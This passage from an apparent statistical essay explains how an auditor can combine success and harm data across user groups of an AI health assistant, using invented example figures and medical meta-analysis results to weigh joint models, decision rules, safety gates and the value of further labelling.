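If ρ and r are both zero, a group's success rate contains no information about its harm rate. But success data can also be useless when both correlations are strong.

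Suppose ρ and r are both negative. A low raw success rate for E then has two possible explanations. If the assistant really serves E badly, E's true harm rate is probably above average, which is a reason to raise the harm estimate. If the success rate is low by chance, E's raw harm rate is probably too high by chance as well, which is a reason to lower the estimate. These two adjustments can cancel exactly.

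With r included, the estimates for a group are

estimates = averages + T × (T + Σ)⁻¹ × (raw values − averages)

where T is the table of between-group variances and covariances and Σ is the corresponding table for sampling errors. *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* uses this approach to estimate the effects in a single clinical trial. Multiplying out the tables shows that the success data drop out of the harm estimate when

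ρ × τ_S / τ_H = r × s_S / s_H

This always holds if the two tables are proportional. For E, with equal spreads, an r of about −0.35 would cancel a ρ of −0.2, and E's separate counts are consistent with an r that low. If ρ were zero and r were −0.35, a joint model would lower E's harm estimate because E's success rate is low. E's actual r of −0.02 is too close to zero to matter, but an auditor without the joint counts would not know that.

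*The role of secondary outcomes in multivariate meta‐analysis* (Copas, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) derives a similar condition for the average effect in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. A study's second outcome adds nothing to the average for the first if the ratio of the study's sampling covariance to the variance of its first outcome is typical of the whole set, even with a large sample or a high correlation. This is probably why a joint analysis of two blood pressure measures, in an example from *Estimating within-study covariances in multivariate meta-analysis with multiple outcomes*, was only slightly more precise than separate analyses, despite an estimated between-study correlation of 0.973.

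### How much can a few groups reveal about ρ?

The calculations so far treat ρ as known. Suppose instead that an auditor has eight groups with so many responses that sampling error is negligible, and finds a correlation of 0.5 between their success and harm rates. Ronald Fisher's standard approximation gives a 95% interval for ρ of about −0.3 to 0.9. With six groups, the interval would be about −0.5 to 0.9. It takes 16 groups for the interval to exclude zero, and even with 50 it would be about 0.3 to 0.7. For an estimate of −0.5, the limits are the same with the signs reversed.

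For group E, values of ρ between −0.9 and 0.3 give an estimated harm rate between 3.3% and 3.7%, with a standard deviation anywhere from unchanged to about a fifth lower. Most of the gain in precision disappears if the auditor can't tell whether ρ is positive or negative, because the auditor then doesn't know whether the success rate should raise or lower the harm estimate. For example, if ρ values of −0.5 and +0.5 are equally plausible after the auditor has seen the data, E's standard deviation is only about 2% lower than in a separate analysis.

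Estimates for real groups also have sampling error, which makes the problem worse. Riley and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of five studies in which sampling error was about as large as the true differences. When the true ρ was 0.8, the model estimated it as exactly +1 in 60.5% of the simulations and exactly −1 in 10.3%. When the true ρ was zero, the estimate was +1 in about 29% of the simulations and −1 in about another 29%.

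When ρ is estimated at +1 or −1, the joint model tends to overestimate the spreads, which widens the intervals and can make a joint analysis less precise than separate ones. In Riley and colleagues' example of 15 HIV trials, the joint model's standard error for the average effect on AIDS or death was 8% larger than the separate model's. The simulations showed no systematic bias in the averages. An error in ρ could be more serious for a single group, because the group's estimate moves in the direction that ρ implies.

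An auditor can vary ρ and see whether the conclusion changes, which statisticians call a tipping-point analysis. *Tipping point analysis for the between-arm correlation in an arm-based evidence synthesis* applies this method to the correlation between the treatment and control groups of clinical trials. A poor estimate of that correlation can also make conclusions invalid.

### Joint and separate analyses in medicine

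Medical researchers usually measure the gain as "borrowing of strength", the percentage by which data on other outcomes reduce the variance of an average effect. Hattle, Burke and colleagues (2022), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of multiple outcomes*, calculated it for 43 systematic reviews, each with two yes-or-no outcomes. Across the 86 outcomes, the median reduction was 9.0% and the mean was 13.2%. A 9% reduction in variance makes an interval about 5% narrower. But 22 outcomes had reductions above 20%, and the largest was 57.2%.

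The reviews came from an earlier comparison, *Empirical and Simulation-Based Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Meta-Analysis for Binary Outcomes* (2013), for which Thomas Trikalinos and colleagues searched the whole Cochrane Library of medical reviews. They concluded that for average effects and their intervals, the choice between joint and separate analysis "has limited practical importance". Hattle and colleagues agree that the gain is often small, but they suggest considering a joint analysis if it is expected to reduce the variance by more than about 15% to 20%. For group E, the reduction is 10% at a ρ of −0.5 and 29% at −0.8.

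Copas and colleagues give an example in which joint estimation helped one outcome much more than the other. In ten trials of blood pressure treatment, adding data on strokes reduced the variance of the estimated effect on cardiovascular disease by only 1.6%. The variance for strokes fell by 11% when data on cardiovascular disease were added, about as much as one additional trial would have reduced it.

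These results don't translate directly to audits, partly because they measure the precision of an average across studies, while an auditor wants an estimate for each group. If every study has the same sampling variances and covariances, adding a second outcome doesn't make the average more precise, but it can still improve the estimate for an individual study. The medical results could therefore understate how much benefit data improves the harm estimate for a group like E.

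Second, Hattle and colleagues' main analysis assumes that the true effects are the same in every study, so all the borrowing comes from the within-study correlation, the counterpart of r. Many of their outcomes are also linked by definition, such as death within 30 days and death by the end of a trial. E's r is close to zero, so any gain would have to come from ρ. Hattle and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they allowed the effects to differ between studies, but they considered those results less reliable because the estimates of ρ were often +1 or −1.

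Joint analysis can also be impractical. Price, Blake and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical comparison of univariate and multivariate meta-analysis*, found that they could apply it to only a minority of reviews about pregnancy and childbirth. The obstacles included missing correlations and models that failed to produce an estimate.

Measuring more kinds of benefit can also improve precision, but it is inefficient. In simulations for *A new multivariate meta-analysis model for many variates and few studies* (2020), joint analyses with ten additional outcomes had intervals about 13% shorter than separate analyses.

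### The gain is larger when harm labels are missing

In medicine, joint analysis helps most clearly when some studies measured only one of the two outcomes. A separate analysis of the missing outcome has to leave those studies out, while a joint analysis can use the outcome they did measure.

In Hattle and colleagues' reviews, borrowing of strength was about half a percentage point higher for each additional percentage point of studies without the outcome of interest. Joint analysis can also change the conclusion, as it did when they reanalysed 12 trials of steroids for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease. The nine trials that reported deaths within 30 days gave an odds ratio of 0.69 (interval 0.48 to 0.98), which suggests that steroids save lives. A joint analysis that also included deaths over the longest follow-up, which all 12 trials reported, gave an odds ratio of 0.89 (interval 0.69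 to 1.15).

Riley and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of ten studies, half of which lacked the second outcome. Joint analysis reduced the standard error for that outcome by 17% when ρ was 0.8, the within-study correlation was zero and the studies were fairly precise. *Multivariate meta-analysis of mixed outcomes* reports a gain in real data on arthritis patients. Only eight groups of patients had results on a disability questionnaire, but the joint model also used ten groups with a score for disease activity. This made the interval for disability 25% narrower, although ρ was very uncertain, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.999.

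An audit has the same structure if success labels are easier to get than harm labels. Checking whether an assistant booked the right appointment may take a few seconds, while judging whether its medical advice was dangerous may require a doctor. Suppose the auditor labels 400 of group E's responses for success but only 40 for harm, and the success rate is still 70%. The reliability of the success rate rises from 57% to 93%. Using the success data then reduces the standard deviation of E's harm estimate by 9% instead of 5% at a ρ of −0.5, and by 30% instead of 16% at −0.8.

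The auditor still needs enough groups with both kinds of label to estimate ρ. The method also assumes that harm labels are missing at random. If the doctor reviewed only responses that looked suspicious, E's 40 harm labels would overstate its harm rate, and the extra success labels would not correct this.

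## Does the joint posterior change decisions?

A better harm estimate is useful only if it might change a decision. After an audit, a developer may have to decide whether to release the assistant to a group, whether to add a safeguard for that group, which of two models to use, and whether to test more cases first. The joint posterior describes a group's success rate and harm rate together, including how they are related. For many of these decisions, the posterior mean of each rate is enough.

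### When only the averages matter

Suppose a successful response is worth 1 and a harmful one costs c, whether or not it also succeeds. The expected value of a response is then

expected value = average success rate − c × average harm rate

This holds however success and harm are related, because the average of a difference is always the difference of the averages. Neither r nor ρ appears in the formula. If one harm cancels out ten successes, group E's value is as follows:

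| Estimates for group E (invented data) | Success rate | Harm rate | Value at a cost of 10 per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 70.0% | 7.5% | −0.05 |
| Pooled, priors worth 40 cases | 74.0% | 5.0% | +0.24 |
| Pooled, priors worth 200 cases | 76.7% | 3.3% | +0.43 |

An assistant that answered nothing would score zero. Under the raw rates, releasing the assistant to group E is therefore slightly worse than not releasing it, but under the pooled rates it is better.

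A correlation can affect this value only by changing the averages. In the log-odds model of the previous section, a ρ of −0.5 lowers E's estimated success rate from 73.6% to 72.2% and raises its harm rate from 3.5% to 3.7%. Together, these changes reduce the value by about 0.03, whereas weakening the priors from 200 cases to 40 reduces it by 0.19.

The same formula applies to a choice between two models. Suppose a second model has pooled rates of 70% for success and 2.5% for harm in group E. If a harm is weighted 10 times as heavily as a success, the second model's value is 0.45, slightly better than the first model's 0.43. If the weight is 5, the first model is better, by 0.60 to 0.575. The two are equal at a weight of about 8, so the developer needs to decide how heavily to weight a harm before considering correlations.

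The decision to add a safeguard for one group is similar. Suppose a filter would halve E's harm rate but lower its success rate by 20 percentage points, because the assistant would refuse more questions. If one harm counts as much as 10 successes, the filter is worth using when E's average harm rate is above 4%. That rate is 3.3% under the stronger prior and 5.0% under the weaker one, so the filter is worth using only under the weaker prior. In the log-odds model, E's average harm rate stays below 4% at every correlation in the previous section's table, so the joint model would not change the decision.

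*A framework for organizing and selecting quantitative approaches for benefit-harm assessment*, a review of methods used in medicine, found none that allowed for a correlation between benefit and harm. If value is additive, ignoring the correlation does not distort the expected value itself.

### When a harm counts differently in a successful answer

The additive formula assumes that a harm is equally bad in a helpful response and a useless one, which may be wrong. A dangerous dose in an otherwise excellent answer could do more damage because the user has more reason to trust it.

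*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI training method for GPT-5 that scores each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores instead of adding them. A response with a severe violation therefore gets zero reward, however helpful it is. With yes-or-no labels, the average reward would be the share of responses that are both successful and harmless. That share is a sensible training target but a poor audit measure, because it treats a dangerous failure as no worse than a polite refusal.

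Yuan and colleagues graded the same responses for safety and helpfulness, four to each of about 9,000 prompts, and averaged helpfulness only over the safe ones. The corresponding rate in group E is 70.3%, or 26 successes among 37 harmless responses. Multiplying it by the 92.5% of responses that are harmless gives 65%, the share that are both successful and harmless.

An auditor who has only the two separate rates can still set limits on that share. When harms are rarer than both successes and failures,

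success rate − harm rate ≤ successful and harmless share ≤ success rate

E's raw rates put the share between 62.5% and 70%, whatever the overlap. If the developer requires at least 65%, the separate rates aren't enough to determine whether E's results meet the requirement. They are enough if the requirement is 60%, which E's results meet, or 75%, which they don't.

The width of this range equals the harm rate, so the overlap between benefit and harm matters far more when harms are common. *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research* (Hamasaki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a treatment that benefits 50 of 100 patients and harms 50. The number who benefit without being harmed could be anything from zero to 50.

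They also reanalyse a trial of two antibiotics with 374 patients in each group. Per 1,000 patients, doripenem led to 86 fewer treatment failures than levofloxacin, but also to 48 more infectious complications, 29 more serious adverse events and 3 more deaths, so the total number of problems was almost the same. Doripenem's problems were concentrated in fewer patients, so 27 more per 1,000 had no problems and 19 more had two. Separate rates for each outcome could not have shown this. However, chance could easily explain a difference of 27 in groups of this size.

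Hamasaki and colleagues suggest grading every combination of outcomes from 0 to 100. For an AI response, a harmless success might score 100, a harmless failure 60, a harmful success 10 and a harmful failure 0. If the two middle grades added up to 100, the average score could be calculated from the separate success and harm rates. Here they add up to 70, so the score also depends on the overlap, meaning how often success and harm occur together. Group E's score is 82.0, but the same separate rates with different overlaps would give scores from 81.3 to 83.5. The choice of grades can matter more than the overlap. In the SPRINT blood pressure trial, for example, different ways of combining the outcomes changed which subgroups stood out.

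The additive formula can also include an extra penalty for harm in a successful response. If that penalty is 5, the overlap lowers the value by at most 5 times the harm rate. With the stronger priors, E's value would be between 0.27 and 0.43, so releasing the assistant would still be better than not answering.

### Decisions that avoid risk

A cautious developer may care about how bad E's true value could be, as well as its average. This depends on the joint posterior:

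variance of value = variance of success rate + c² × variance of harm rate − 2c × covariance

If a low success rate and a high harm rate tend to occur together, their covariance is negative and the value is more uncertain. With the stronger priors and a harm weight of 10, E's value has a 90% probability of exceeding 0.28 if the two rates are uncorrelated. That threshold falls to 0.26 if their posterior correlation is −0.5 and rises to 0.30 if it is +0.5. The effect is small because the harm rate, once multiplied by 10, accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the value.

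*Joint distribution approaches to simultaneously quantifying benefit and risk* (Shaffer and Watterberg, 2006) applies an additive value to a trial of hydrocortisone for extremely small newborns. Among babies exposed to an infection before birth, 28 of 73 given the drug survived without needing extra oxygen at the time of assessment, compared with 18 of 76 given a placebo. But 8 babies given the drug had a perforated gut, compared with 1 given the placebo. Three of those 8 were also among the 28 who survived without needing extra oxygen.

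If one additional survivor offsets one perforation, the drug has a 72% probability of doing more good than harm. Repeating the calculation for every possible overlap between survival and perforation gives probabilities from 71% to 76%, so although the overlap was worth recording, it could hardly have changed the conclusion.

Correlation matters more in some other cases. Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2022), in *A comparison of various aggregation functions in multi-criteria decision analysis*, simulated trials with 100 patients on each of two treatments. They recommended a treatment only if the probability that its score was better exceeded 80%. With an additive score, a correlation of 0.8 between benefit and harm changed the chance of recommending a treatment by at least 2.5 percentage points in 21% of the 729 comparisons. With a score that multiplied the benefit rate by the harmless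 rate, the chance changed by at least that much in 14% of comparisons.

The choice of score had a much larger effect. In one comparison, the first treatment helped 50% of patients and harmed 50%, while the second helped 20% and harmed 10%. The first treatment was recommended in 2% of trials under the additive score and in 70% under the multiplied score. Menzies and colleagues prefer multiplied scores because an additive score can favor a treatment that hardly helps anyone.

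### Rules with two targets

A developer may require a high probability that a group meets both a success target and a harm target. If the separate probabilities are p₁ and p₂, then

p₁ + p₂ − 1 ≤ probability of meeting both ≤ the smaller of p₁ and p₂

If a group meets each of two targets with probability 0.9, it meets both with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. That probability is 0.81 if the two rates are independent, and between 0.80 and 0.83 if they follow a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation between -0.5 and 0.5. The joint posterior can therefore change the decision if the required probability of meeting both targets is 0.82, but not if it is 0.75.

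When a group almost certainly meets one target, its probability of meeting both is close to its probability of meeting the other. With the stronger priors, group E has a 99% probability of a success rate above 70% and a 74% probability of a harm rate below 4%, so its probability of meeting both targets is between 73% and 74%.

In an example with real data, Shaffer and Watterberg consider hydrocortisone clearly superior if it raises survival without oxygen by more than 20 percentage points and perforations by no more than 10. The joint posterior gives this a probability of 13%. Multiplying the two separate probabilities gives the same result because benefit and harm were almost unrelated in this trial.

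In simulations in *Decision-making with multiple correlated binary outcomes in clinical trials* (2019), a rule that requires success on every outcome also needs more data than one that requires a good weighted total. *Bayesian multivariate logistic regression for superiority and inferiority decision-making* (2022) finds that the sample size for the every-outcome rule appears less sensitive to correlation between the outcomes than that for the weighted total.

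### A direct test in simulated drug trials

In their simulated trials with six small subgroups, Cao and colleagues also compared joint and separate decision rules directly. Half of the patients received a new drug and half a control treatment. The separate rule recommends the drug for a subgroup if

Pr(drug is less toxic) > η₁ and Pr(extra benefit exceeds δ) > η₂

where δ is the smallest benefit worth having and η₁ and η₂ are required probabilities. The joint rule has a single requirement:

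Pr(drug is less toxic and extra benefit exceeds δ) > η

After 10,000 simulations of each scenario, they found a "negligible difference" between the two rules.

The choice of model made more difference. Cao and colleagues tested their flexible model with four categories, each with a prior probability of 25%. They also tested a simpler joint model in which a subgroup resembles the others in both benefit and toxicity or in neither, each with a prior probability of 50%. They compared these models with an ordinary hierarchical model, separate analyses of each subgroup, and a version that pooled benefit and toxicity independently.

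Comparing the flexible joint model with the independent version shows how much the correlation adds to power, the chance of recommending a drug that really is safer and effective. The models had similar power when only one of the two effects varied between subgroups. When both effects varied widely and had a correlation of −0.94, the joint model had about 5% more power on average. Cao and colleagues conclude that how much the models borrow depends mainly on how similar the subgroups are, and less on the correlation.

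A correlation of −0.94 is close to the strongest possible, so most audits would probably gain less than 5%. We can also learn little from the simulations about the within-response correlation, r. Simulated patients who benefited more tended to have less toxicity, but none of the models included a term for this relationship within patients.

### A gate that uses one outcome

A developer who is mainly worried about harm can ignore the success data and require a high probability that a group's pooled harm rate is acceptable. Acharya and Yener (2026), in *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies*, use a similar "safety gate" to decide which groups of patients should receive a health intervention. They group similar patients and estimate how much each group's risk of disease would fall if, for example, its members had lower blood glucose. A hierarchical normal model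 pools these estimated benefits, rather than harm rates, and a group passes if its posterior probability of benefiting is at least 90%.

In the glucose and obesity analyses, the pooled gate selected the same patients as having no gate. A stricter gate, which required a cautious lower limit on each group's own benefit to be above zero, admitted no group to the glucose intervention. The estimated share of people without diabetes was then 64.7%, compared with 73.0% to 73.5% under the ungated policies. These estimates show that too strict a gate can worsen outcomes, but because they come from observational data and hypothetical interventions, they don't show that the pooled gate selects the right patients.

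For the invented health assistant, a comparable gate would require a 90% probability that a group's harm rate is below 4%. With the stronger prior, every group except E passes. F's probability is 95%, although it has only 25 cases. With a flat prior, that probability would be 65% and F would fail, so F passes mainly because of data from the other groups.

The gate and the additive formula give different results for E. Under the formula, E's average harm rate of 3.3% is too low to justify the filter. But E fails the gate, which requires a 90% probability that the harm rate is below 4%, because its probability is only 74%. The formula already weights each harm ten times as heavily as a success. Adding the gate makes sense if that weight leaves something out, such as lost trust, or if the developer doubts that E is exchangeable with the other groups.

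### What would more information be worth?

The remaining decision is whether to collect more data. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, explain the standard way to calculate this. The expected value of sample information is

expected value of the best choice after seeing new data − expected value of the best choice now

The net benefit of collecting data is the data's value minus its cost. No amount of data can be worth more than knowing the true rate exactly.

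With the stronger prior, group E's average harm rate is 3.3%, so the developer would not use the filter for that group. If an auditor labels 40 more responses and finds y harms, E's pooled rate becomes (8 + y) / 280. This exceeds 4% only if the auditor finds at least four harms, which has a probability of about 6%. The developer would then add the filter and gain 5 times the new harm rate, minus 0.20 for the lost successes. Averaged over all possible results, the 40 labels are worth 0.0012 per question. With 200 more labels, the chance of a different decision rises to 19%.

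The value of a joint model can be put on the same scale. Fleischhacker, Fok and colleagues (2023), in *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process*, show that when the goal is to minimize squared error, n more cases provide this share of the maximum possible gain:

n / (n + prior strength)

E's prior strength is now 240, because it includes the 40 responses already labelled. As calculated in the previous section, the success data reduce the variance of E's harm estimate by about 10% if ρ is −0.5 and 29% if ρ is −0.8. By this formula, those reductions are equivalent to just under 30 and just under 100 more harm labels, respectively.

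| Information about group E (invented data) | Expected gain per 10,000 questions, in successes |
|---|---|
| Joint model, ρ known to be −0.5 | about 8 |
| 40 more harm labels | 12 |
| Joint model, ρ known to be −0.8 | about 31 |
| 200 more harm labels | 52 |
| E's exact harm rate | 112 |

The joint model needs no new labels if the auditor has already recorded successes, so a gain of 8 could be worthwhile. But most of that gain disappears if the auditor doesn't know the sign of ρ. Testing more cases from group E helps whether or not the auditor knows the sign, and 200 more labels help more than even a strong, known correlation.

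A single extra label would have no value here, because even if the response were harmful, E's pooled rate would rise only to 9 in 241, or 3.7%, and the developer would still not use the filter. An auditor who considers one label at a time would stop immediately, although 40 labels together have a positive value. *HB-PVI* (2026), a study of systems that recognize people's activities, used a one-step-ahead rule. In its main analysis, the expected value of the next step was zero in all 470 decisions, so the system always stopped collecting labels. That result alone doesn't show that a larger batch would have had no value.

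In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this mistake when choosing between ways of adapting an image classifier. Their method stops labeling when no sequence of labels within the remaining budget could change the choice, or when the possible gain is too small to justify another label. On one set of distorted images, it reached 79.3% accuracy with about 612 labels, while a method without this stopping rule needed 7,065 labels to reach 79.2%. They also show that more labels make the wrong decision more likely if the selection of cases to label is sufficiently biased.

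New data must also provide information about what the decision depends on. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) gives the example of a trial run in which a company observes an AI system's errors but not the benefits of using it. Such a run doesn't help estimate the benefits, but it may be worth funding for what the company can learn about risk.

Someone must then act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company that received new evaluation findings every two weeks but changed its production system only three times during the study. The paper suggests that the company was probably limited by its capacity to make repairs rather than by a lack of information. If the developer of the health assistant could not build a filter for group E, more harm labels would have no value for that decision.

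The total value of information also depends on how many people it affects. If group E asks 10,000 questions a year, 200 more labels are worth 52 successes, or about five avoided harms. If it asks 500, they are worth less than three successes, which may be less than the labels cost. An auditor who relied on this calculation alone would keep testing the largest groups and leave small ones with poor estimates. A developer who thinks every group is entitled to a reliable safety check must therefore set a minimum number of cases for each group, even where the expected gain doesn't cover the cost.
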